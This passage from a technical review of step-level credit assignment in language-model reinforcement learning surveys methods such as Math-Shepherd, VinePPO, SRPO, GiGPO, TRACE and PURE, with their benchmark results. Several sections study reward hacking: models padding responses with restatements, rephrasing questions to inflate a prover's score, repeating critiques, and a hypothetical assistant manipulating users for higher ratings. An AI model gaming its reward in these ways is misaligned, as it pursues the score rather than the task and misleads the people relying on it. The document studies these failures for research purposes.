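Most of this evidence is indirect. The papers on segments and sentences check their step scores only with examples, such as low rewards for repeated sentences in an answer about earthquakes. Liu and colleagues judge iStar by how well the trained agents perform. Best-of-N selection uses step scores but tests only which finished solution ranks highest, so a reward model can do well on it while giving low scores to the wrong steps.

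Nikulkov ran a direct test on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and a perfect score is 100.

| Reward model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | General preferences | 23.7 |
| Attention-based division, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 24.7 |
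| Implicit, DPO loss, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| RLHFlow, Llama 3.1 8B | Step labels | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 |

Reward models can evidently learn something about where errors are from final answers alone, and they outperformed one model trained on step labels. The best step-labelled models still score much higher, probably in part because they started from a model specialized in mathematics. The outcome-trained models also benefited slightly from step labels, because Nikulkov chose their decision thresholds using the grade-school problems, one of the benchmark's four parts. TCRM scored 68.9 on that part and 28.3 on the hardest one. The drop to 23.7 with general preferences suggests that training on ordinary preference data doesn't teach a model to find errors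 in mathematical reasoning.

Implicit rewards seem less effective for guiding a search. In beam search, a reward model repeatedly picks the most promising partial solutions and a language model extends them. With 100 samples on MATH-500 and reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47.5% for implicit rewards, 58.1% for an ordinary outcome reward model and 63.0% for CRM. This may be because the running totals of implicit rewards are relative to the reference model's expected endings for that problem, and because some of their accuracy in ranking complete solutions may come from information that appears late in the solution.

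ProcessBench is also an imperfect test of TCRM, because TCRM estimates the expected final score, not whether each step is correct. Even a perfect value function would lose points wherever the two differ. Comparing TCRM's estimates with sampled continuations, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did for RREDCoT, would be a fairer test.

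## Can a step's contribution be measured by regenerating what follows it?

The sampled continuations that served as a check on RREDCoT can also supply the credit directly. To score a step, stop just before it and have the model finish the response several times, then do the same from just after it. Score every finished response in the usual way. With $K$ continuations from each point, the estimated credit is the difference between the two average scores:

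$$\hat c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{\text{after}}_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{\text{before}}_k$$

Averages of random samples like these are called *Monte Carlo* estimates. Here they are used to estimate the change in value across the step, which equals the advantage when the response is plain text.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from before a step and 2 of 8 from after it. The estimated credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, with a standard error of

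$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.22$$

The step probably lowered the success rate, but the true drop could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Most steps have a far smaller effect. When the success rate is near 50%, a change of five percentage points is two standard errors from zero only with about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it.

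A response with 20 steps needs continuations from 20 points: the prompt and the end of every step except the last, where the score is already known. Eight continuations per point makes 160, but the later ones are shorter, so the total is about 84 full responses' worth of text. In practice, a program or a reward model has to score all 160, rather than a person. Neighbouring steps share a point, so the errors in their credit are linked. If too many continuations happen to succeed after step 3, step 3 gets too much credit and step 4 gets too little by the same amount.

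### Math-Shepherd

An early use of continuations was to label steps for training a process reward model. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model write eight continuations from the end of each step in solutions to maths problems with known answers. A *hard* label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and a *soft* label is the fraction of continuations that do. This labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to harder ones without human annotators.

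Both kinds of label describe the model's chance of success after the step, not how much the step changed that chance. A hard label would count the harmful step in the example above as good, because two of the eight continuations still succeeded.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against 160 steps they annotated by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. This is likely, because one successful continuation is enough to label a step correct. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, but reward models trained on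 the two kinds performed about equally well. The labels were noticeably worse when the model writing the continuations had not trained on the questions, so agreement may be lower than 86% on new problems.

PPO with step rewards from the resulting reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder ones. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

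### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) generates continuations during training to replace PPO's value function. The current model generates nine continuations from the end of each reasoning step, and their average score is the value at that point. All tokens in a step share its credit. The model doesn't train on the continuations themselves.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find $a/b$, given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. Its estimated chance of success is 40% at the start and still 40% after the first step, where it says it will expand the left-hand side. The chance rises to 100% after the second step, where it does the expansion. The second step therefore gets a credit of 0.6, and the other four get 0. Most steps in the paper's data likewise had little or no effect on the chance of success.

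The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. GSM8K contains grade-school problems and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

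PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of better estimates. To check the learned value network, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed near-exact values from 256 continuations per point. On MATH with the 7B model, the network's average error was 0.11, compared with 0.03 for VinePPO. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and tested how often the best one could be identified from each method's estimates. For most of training, the network's estimates did little better than chance.

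The network looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in final scores. Much of this variance probably comes from some problems being easier than others, and a network can predict a problem's difficulty well without being able to tell which of two next steps is better. Its errors also grew later in the solution, where the text was less like its training data. VinePPO's errors shrank there, because the outcome is often nearly settled and most continuations end with the same result.

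Generating the continuations made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the larger one. VinePPO still took less total time to reach PPO's best accuracy, by a factor of 3.0 for the small model and 1.5 for the larger one. With one continuation per point, the small model scored 19.9% on MATH, compared with 18.1% under PPO, and with three it scored 21.2%. The estimates are unbiased with any number of continuations, so training can average out much of the noise. These solutions were fairly short, though, and the method is much less practical when a response runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

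### Progress under a different model

If the current model almost never solves a problem, nearly all continuations fail and every step gets a credit of about zero. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose letting a different model, the *prover*, finish the response. A step's progress is the change in the prover's chance of success. Training then rewards each step with

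$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the expected final score if the current model $\pi$ continues after the step, $A^\mu$ is the step's advantage if the prover $\mu$ continues, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

Using the current model as its own prover would add nothing new. The policy gradient on final scores already follows the model's own advantages on average, so adding them again only makes the update larger. (VinePPO's gain comes from estimating those same advantages with less error.)

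A prover can also be too strong. Consider one that makes $K$ attempts at finishing the response and keeps a correct one if there is any. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises $p$ from 5% to 15%:

| Attempts, $K$ | Prover's success before | After | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
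| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

With 128 attempts, the prover succeeds whether or not the model takes the step, so the step seems worthless. In tests of beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two. The best prover can even be weaker than the model it helps. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the 9-billion-parameter version was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter one. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of by how much the step changed that chance. The trained models learned only to rephrase the question, which left the prover's chance of success high.

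Progress resembles potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. If each step also received the progress rewards of all later steps, they would cancel and leave the advantages unchanged. Here each step receives only its own progress reward, which changes the training signal but removes the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A step that helps the prover might not help the model in training. According to the paper's theory, the prover's chance of success should therefore depend strongly on which step the model takes, and the steps that help the prover should not differ too much from those that help the model.

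In practice, a separate network learns to predict progress by training on continuations sampled in advance, so they don't have to be generated throughout reinforcement learning. With 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, adding these predictions to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7%. Training also needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as with the outcome reward alone.

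### Restarting from the error

Sampling continuations from every step spends most of them on steps that made no difference. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) restart from a single point instead. Their main method, SRPO, samples attempts until one fails, then asks the same model to find the first wrong step and write four new continuations from just before it. SRPO compares their scores with one another, as GRPO does, and trains only on the new text in these continuations. Four ordinary attempts from the prompt complete the batch. SRPO doesn't score individual steps, and credit is still uniform within each continuation.

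The paper's theory shows why the choice of restarting point should matter. If only a tenth of the points in a model's attempts offered a worthwhile improvement, knowing exactly which ones would cut the samples needed for one update by a factor of 100 and make the guaranteed improvement about five times as large.

SRPO scored highest on seven of ten reasoning benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, although some scores varied by more than ten points between runs. On programming problems, it reached the same pass rate as GRPO two to three times as fast. Restarting from a random step performed only about as well as GRPO, so the gain seems to come from choosing the right place to restart. Yet about half of the model's choices came after the first error, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, so the mistake stayed in the text.

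In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have the model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution, find the first error and write one corrected step to replace the faulty one. They then fine-tune the model to write that step after the original steps that came before the error, and follow this with ordinary reinforcement learning. They discard corrections that give away the final answer.

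They tested the corrections on 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, using 32 continuations from each point:

| Continuations start | Problems solved at least once | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first error | 31 | 0.073% |
| Just after the error | 29 | 0.071% |
| After a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
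| After a correction written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

(The three lowest rates look too low for the counts beside them, since solving 31 problems just once each in 334 × 32 continuations would already give 0.29%.) On either measure, the first two rows barely differ. Regeneration would give the error almost zero credit, because the model nearly always fails with or without it. Yet a better step at the same place more than doubled the number of problems solved. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems was nearly 14 points above the base model's. However, the method doesn't measure credit, and it relies on the model's reading of a reference solution, which many tasks don't have.

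### When an agent can't go back

Restarting a text response only requires feeding the text back into the model. Restarting an agent is harder because it may have sent an email, bought something or overwritten a file, and a website may have changed since it looked. The formal identification result requires restoring the earlier state, which a simulator or a snapshot of the whole machine can sometimes do. Even then, Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much the results vary on their own, since feeding text back in doesn't reproduce every detail of the model's internal state. The amount of computation is another obstacle. One household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, and each continuation from an early step would be nearly as long.

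GiGPO, the method in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), avoids extra runs by using states that recur across existing ones. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results in the simulated shop WebShop. GiGPO groups the actions the agent took from that state and compares the scores that followed, discounting later rewards.

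In the paper's example, one attempt opens the wrong item from the results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step and a purchase right after opening the correct item, the numbers would be:

| Action on the results page | Discounted score | Minus the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
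| Open the wrong item, then recover | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. GiGPO adds these step advantages to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists success rates with a 7-billion-parameter model of 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO on ALFWorld, and 66.1% and 75.2% on WebShop. In that paper's own tests with a smaller model on ALFWorld, step credit alone gave 84.6%, whole-attempt credit alone 85.9%, and an equal mixture 93.1%. One reason whole-attempt credit still matters may be that attempts can reach identical pages after different histories, so comparing their next steps isn't always fair.

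*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter match that also covers recent history, by default the last three actions and observations. When several attempts take the same action from matching states with the same result, SALT gives that step the average of the attempts' advantages. Suppose four attempts make the same wrong click and only one recovers, with advantages of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The click gets −0.5 in all four, while the steps that led to the recovery keep their +1. However, a pointless step that occurs only in the successful attempt also keeps its +1. With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, SALT raised success from 72.5% to 77.8% on ALFWorld and from 72.4% to 76.2% on WebShop. With RLOO, it helped on ALFWorld, but WebShop success fell from 76.8% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs.

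Both methods depend on states recurring, which is less likely when an agent can type any search query it likes. For search tasks with a known answer, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure how much each tool call helps a language model predict that answer. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript after $k$ tool calls and gives the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the answer's tokens. The credit for the next call is

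$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}, \qquad d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$$

If a call moves the average log-probability from −2.0 to −0.95, then $d$ falls from 2.1 to 1.05 and the credit is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The sum of the credits depends only on the first and last transcripts, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless calls. A search may only list links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own $\delta$ and those of the next two calls, then adds a fraction of this to the GRPO advantage.

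The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches over a fixed set of documents.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, as one might expect if few states recur. The results come from single training runs. TRACE is also sensitive to its settings, and looking too many calls ahead lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below GRPO's. Tao and colleagues tested the method only on questions with short, known answers. Like any value change, the credit also includes luck in what the tool returned. It probably also rises when a page mentions the answer without giving any reason to believe it.

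### Recoverable or correct?

A continuation can repair a wrong step or go wrong after a right one, so success after a step measures the value at that point, not whether the steps so far are correct. The same is true of outcome reward models. A correct step even gets negative credit if it leads towards a proof that the model can't finish when an easier route was available.

Samanta and colleagues provide a rough measure of the gap on programming problems. They compared openings that stopped before the first error with openings that included it, again using Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded from 28.7% of the sound openings and 16.3% of the faulty ones. Math-Shepherd's hard labels would therefore mark 71% of the sound openings as bad. With equal numbers of each kind, 36% of the openings labelled good would contain an error, and 46% of those labelled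 bad would be sound. The openings all came from failed attempts, where the model was already struggling, so labels should be more accurate on easier problems, as Math-Shepherd's 86% suggests.

All of this is fine when the aim is to raise the final score. The policy gradient uses exactly this quantity, and a mistake that the model always corrects doesn't lower that score. It becomes a problem when developers treat the numbers as judgements of correctness, or when the final check can't detect bad reasoning. If a wrong argument often ends in the right answer, regeneration will reward its steps.

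A step's score also changes as the model improves, because a mistake lowers the score less once the model can correct it in later steps. A process reward model trained on an earlier model's continuations will then give outdated scores, even though the correctness of the steps hasn't changed.

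## Does step-level credit train better models than one score per response?

Most of the step-level methods described so far beat whole-response credit in their developers' own tests. The general question of whether finer credit helps is older, and the first two studies to compare outcome and process supervision directly had different results.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the percentage of problems the model gets wrong. *Trace error* is the percentage of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

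The outcome-supervised model started from five worked examples and then trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-supervised model learned to imitate the dataset's full human-written solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the final answer was chosen by either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

| Training | How the answer is chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
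|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Worked solutions, then RL with outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Worked solutions, then RL with process model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

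The final-answer errors are close within each pair, although people write only one to four tokens for a final answer and hundreds for a worked solution. The trace errors differ much more. In one trace error, the outcome-supervised model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right number of face masks.

In the last two rows, the model trained on the best of its own candidates. With the outcome model, it kept the best of 96 complete solutions, and with the process model, it kept the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn. The results were nearly the same, but when each trained model gave only its most likely answer, the outcome version did better, with an error of 31.2% against 34.4%. The trace errors are rough. The 3.4% would be 0% if both raters had to object to a step and 6.8% if only one did.

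This was a weak test of process rewards, because the process model learned from a small set of annotated solutions and started from the outcome model's parameters. The outcome model also acted like a process model. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because spotting a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They expect outcome models to act less like process models outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

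Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and far more step labels, and process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. But they tested only how well reward models select among finished answers, and did no reinforcement learning. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The process model's choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, while the outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

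The process model was trained on labels for mostly convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome model was trained on an ordinary sample about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which smaller reward models were trained on identical solutions, with the large process model replacing the human labellers. One small model was trained on the large model's step labels, another on its labels for whole solutions, and a third on a check of the final answer. The model trained on step labels did best at every data size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The one trained on whole-solution labels also did better than the one trained on answer checks, because the large model could mark down bad reasoning that reached the right answer. So the advantage of step labels over answer checking came partly from better judgement of the solutions and partly from identifying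 where the error was.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Uesato's results to the amount of data. In their experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision performed better when there was more of it. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. If most solutions contain an error, labeling another one "incorrect" adds little information, but marking where the error occurs adds more. Both explanations concern how well a reward model ranks solutions from a fixed language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model changes and can learn to write solutions that the reward model overrates.

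### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that outcome data can be almost as good as step data for learning from a fixed collection of trajectories. The learner first fits a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. If the collection $D$ has $|D|$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the error in the predicted score of a policy is at most of the order

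$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The coefficient $C$ measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it.

Errors on individual steps can cancel. A fitted function could overrate step 3 by one point, underrate step 7 by one point and still match every total. It would then misjudge a new policy that kept step 3 and changed step 7. The proof limits this danger by using situations that many trajectories pass through. If the fitted errors before such a situation varied between trajectories, some combinations of beginning and ending would have the wrong total, and the mismatch would be detectable in the data.

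In a text response, the situation at each step is everything written so far, so only one beginning leads to it. Suppose the data policy chooses evenly between two options at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the better one. $C$ is 2 if a situation includes only the step number, but it reaches $2^{10}$, or 1,024, at the last step if a situation includes the whole text. The paper acknowledges that for language models treated token by token, covering situations essentially means covering whole trajectories. Guarantees for step data depend on the same coefficient, so step labels don't avoid the problem. The two kinds of data remain comparable in theory, but neither guarantee is very useful for long text.

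"Almost as good" can also mean a large gap on long tasks. The number of trajectories the bound requires grows with $H^3$, so going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies it by 1,000 if nothing else changes. With pairwise preferences, the error bound gains a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. For $V = 5$, that factor is about 22,000.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels over having a learner find the wrong step in a chain of reasoning from the final answer alone. For a chain of $n$ steps, the labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $n/\ln n$, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This doesn't contradict the other theorem, which ignores factors that grow as a power of the length.

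*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that outcomes can show whether a step was correct only if correct and incorrect steps lead to different outcomes. The false statement about days didn't change the answer, so checking answers would never penalize it. Step labels would, which may be why outcome and process supervision differed so much more in trace error than in final-answer error.

### Unbiased but noisy

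A second theorem, the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, states that the response score alone gives the right policy gradient on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents the theorem, which assumes that every token has an unknown true reward and that a response's score is the sum of these rewards.

The proof extends the argument about baselines. Ideally, a token's multiplier would include only the rewards from that token onwards. The full score also includes earlier rewards, but these are already fixed when the model chooses the token, so they act as a baseline and don't change the average gradient.

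The rewards of other steps make the gradient for a given step noisier. Suppose a response has ten independent steps, each worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its score is their sum. A good step raises the expected score by 0.5 compared with an average step, but the total of the other nine steps has a standard deviation of 1.5. The good step's average effect reaches two standard errors above zero only after 36 attempts that include it. With a hundred steps, this takes about 400 attempts, while a learner given the step's own reward would need only one in either case.

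He and colleagues acknowledge that one sampled response gives an inexact estimate. They suggest that PPO, or their new algorithm that samples continuations from selected points, may learn more efficiently than GRPO if its extra requirements are met. So the theorem shows that token rewards aren't necessary for a correct average gradient, a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

The theorem also takes the score as given. Methods that only redistribute that score can reduce noise, but they can't correct a checker's mistakes. Adding new judgements of the steps can change what the model is trained to do.

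### DeepSeek-R1 and later systems

The best-known case for whole-response credit comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, scoring each response with simple rules that check its answer and format. The model solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems.

The developers had tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they did so because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that such a model needs its own retraining.

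The first two reasons are specific to steps, but the third applies to any learned reward model, including one that scores whole responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training continues, and for tasks without a reliable check the developers ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of training steps. The choice was therefore partly between a fixed rule and a learned reward model. R1-Zero shows that uniform credit can train a strong reasoning model when answers are easy to check. The abandoned early attempt at step rewards is weaker evidence that they can't work, and "inevitably" seems too strong given the later successes of PRIME and similar methods.

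At least one later system, described in *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) from Alibaba, also used uniform credit on a task with many steps. Its agent reads a very long document in pieces, and after each piece it updates a written memory and plans what to look for next. The developers score only the final answer and give the resulting advantage to every memory update and plan. On tasks of 1 to 4 million tokens, the trained agent scored 9.48 points higher than the baseline agent. The developers used GRPO because a value network would have needed too much compute with such long inputs, so their choice is little evidence of whether good step rewards would have worked better.

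Research on agents, by contrast, has been moving toward step-level signals. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, attributes this shift to single outcomes becoming less informative as tasks lengthen. Zhang describes one symptom of this problem, reporting that the developers of the RAGEN training framework saw agents trained with GRPO end up repeating the same tool call with the same inputs. The developers' explanation is that noisy whole-trajectory credit can't distinguish useful exploration from repetition. Chen and colleagues also warn that step signals can mislead researchers if training and evaluation rely on the same mistaken idea of progress.

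### Adding and dropping steps

Even accurate step scores can reward the wrong behaviour when training adds them up. Suppose a process reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The last column subtracts 1 from every score, which doesn't change the ranking of individual steps.

| Response | Sum of scores | Sum after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps at 0.9 each | 3.6 | −0.4 |
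| The same, plus six restatements at 0.9 each | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| One vague step at 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

With the original scores, the model gains reward by padding its response, and after the subtraction it gains reward by replacing the solution with one vague step. Shifting every step's reward by a constant changes the total by that constant times the number of steps, so it can change which response scores highest. Shifting a whole-response reward by a constant doesn't affect which response is best.

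Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it has the same fault. If a response already has a 90% chance of success, every harmless sentence adds another 0.9 to its total reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that such rewards can make a worse policy optimal, while rewarding each step by its advantage preserves the best policy. The advantage is zero for a sentence that leaves the chance of success unchanged.

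*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a reward model that writes critiques. The process reward measured how well its critiques matched human ones. When this reward counted only how many human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized unmatched critiques worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The developers then instructed the judge to check for repetition before comparing the model's critiques with the human ones.

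### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify summing as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, bases a response's value on its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest reward, the return for step $t$ of a response with $n$ steps is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

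The worst step and everything before it get the lowest reward, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE rescales each step's reward and then adds up the rewards from each step onwards as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

A low temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. Here is an invented response whose third step is wrong, before any baseline:

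| Step | Reward | Ordinary sum from here on | Worst-step return | PURE's formula, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.09 |

The ordinary sum strongly reinforces the first step of a failed response and barely penalizes the mistake. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real response with three planning steps and six solution steps. Summing made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model could learn to plan without solving the problem. PURE made every step less likely and reduced the first mistake the most.

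Adding two opening restatements worth 0.8 each would raise the first step's ordinary sum from 1.4 to 3.0, but its worst-step return would stay at −0.6. But at a temperature of $T = 1$, PURE's formula would raise the return from −0.02 to +0.15, so setting the temperature too high restores some of the reward for padding. Using the minimum also favours short responses, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw responses shrink to one step or none, and they adjusted PURE's baseline partly to prevent this.

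The PURE experiments trained three Qwen models using a process reward model trained on Lightman's human step labels. PURE performed about as well as training on answer checks, in only about 30% as many training steps. When the step rewards were summed instead, training collapsed at the start. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from combining PURE with a small share of answer checks (10%). It scored 82.5% on AMC 2023 and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

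Training with answer checks had problems too, and could collapse within five updates when the checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct. These results are good evidence that training can succeed or fail depending on how it combines step rewards. They are weaker evidence that step rewards make training more efficient, because the count of training steps leaves out the compute needed to run the process reward model and the work of collecting its human labels.

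### Equal budgets

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment reported about their experiments:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with whole-trajectory credit | 40 |
| Separate test of the credit-assignment component | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 in full, 21 in part |
| Extra cost of credit assignment as a number | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
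| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents or groups of agents. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, and missing information doesn't mean a method fails. But many of the reported gains are only a few points, and gains that small are hard to tell from luck without repeated runs.

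The amount of text generated matters just as much. Suppose a response has 20 steps and the chance of success stays near 50% throughout. Under uniform credit, the multiplier on each step's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimating a step's credit from eight continuations sampled before it and eight sampled after it would reduce the standard deviation to 0.25, and so the variance to a quarter. But doing this for every step takes as much text as generating 84 more responses. Training on all 85 responses with uniform credit would divide the variance of the average gradient by 85.

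In practice, continuations compare more favourably, because the model doesn't train on them and because those started late in a response mostly end the same way. VinePPO and SRPO saved time in their tests, which favours finer credit, but those tests didn't include long agent tasks.

According to Zhang, no study has systematically tested whether a fixed compute budget is better used for more attempts with crude credit or fewer attempts with precise credit. He conjectures that more attempts may be better for short reasoning problems and finer credit for long agent tasks. The noise in uniform credit grows with response length, but so does the compute needed for continuations. Sampling them at every step of a 100-step response would generate as much text as about 400 full responses. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for step signals that need little compute, such as implicit rewards,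 than for continuations from every step.

Savings in one part of training may not carry over to the rest. Zhang describes CARL, a method that updates only the actions where the agent was most uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, but it didn't necessarily need fewer attempts, which often use the most resources when training an agent. Finer credit should also help most on long tasks, but existing tests use shorter ones, with 5 to 30 turns by Zhang's count.

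## How would recursive reward modelling supply finer feedback?

The methods so far start from a score that a person or program can give, but for long or technical work, even that score may be hard to get right. Hardly anyone can judge a corporate network, a folded protein or a large body of new code by looking at it. Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* for such cases. AI assistants help people evaluate another AI system's work, and the assistants learn to do this by the same method.

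The procedure first uses ordinary reward modelling to train an agent $A_1$ on a task whose outcomes people can judge unaided. At each later step $k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps people evaluate outcomes, and these assisted judgements are used to train the reward model for $A_k$. The assistant might summarize a large amount of data or solve a small problem that the person has split off from the evaluation. Its task has to be narrower and easier than the one it helps to judge. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, assistants could summarize the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop, which most educated people could do even though few could write a good novel.

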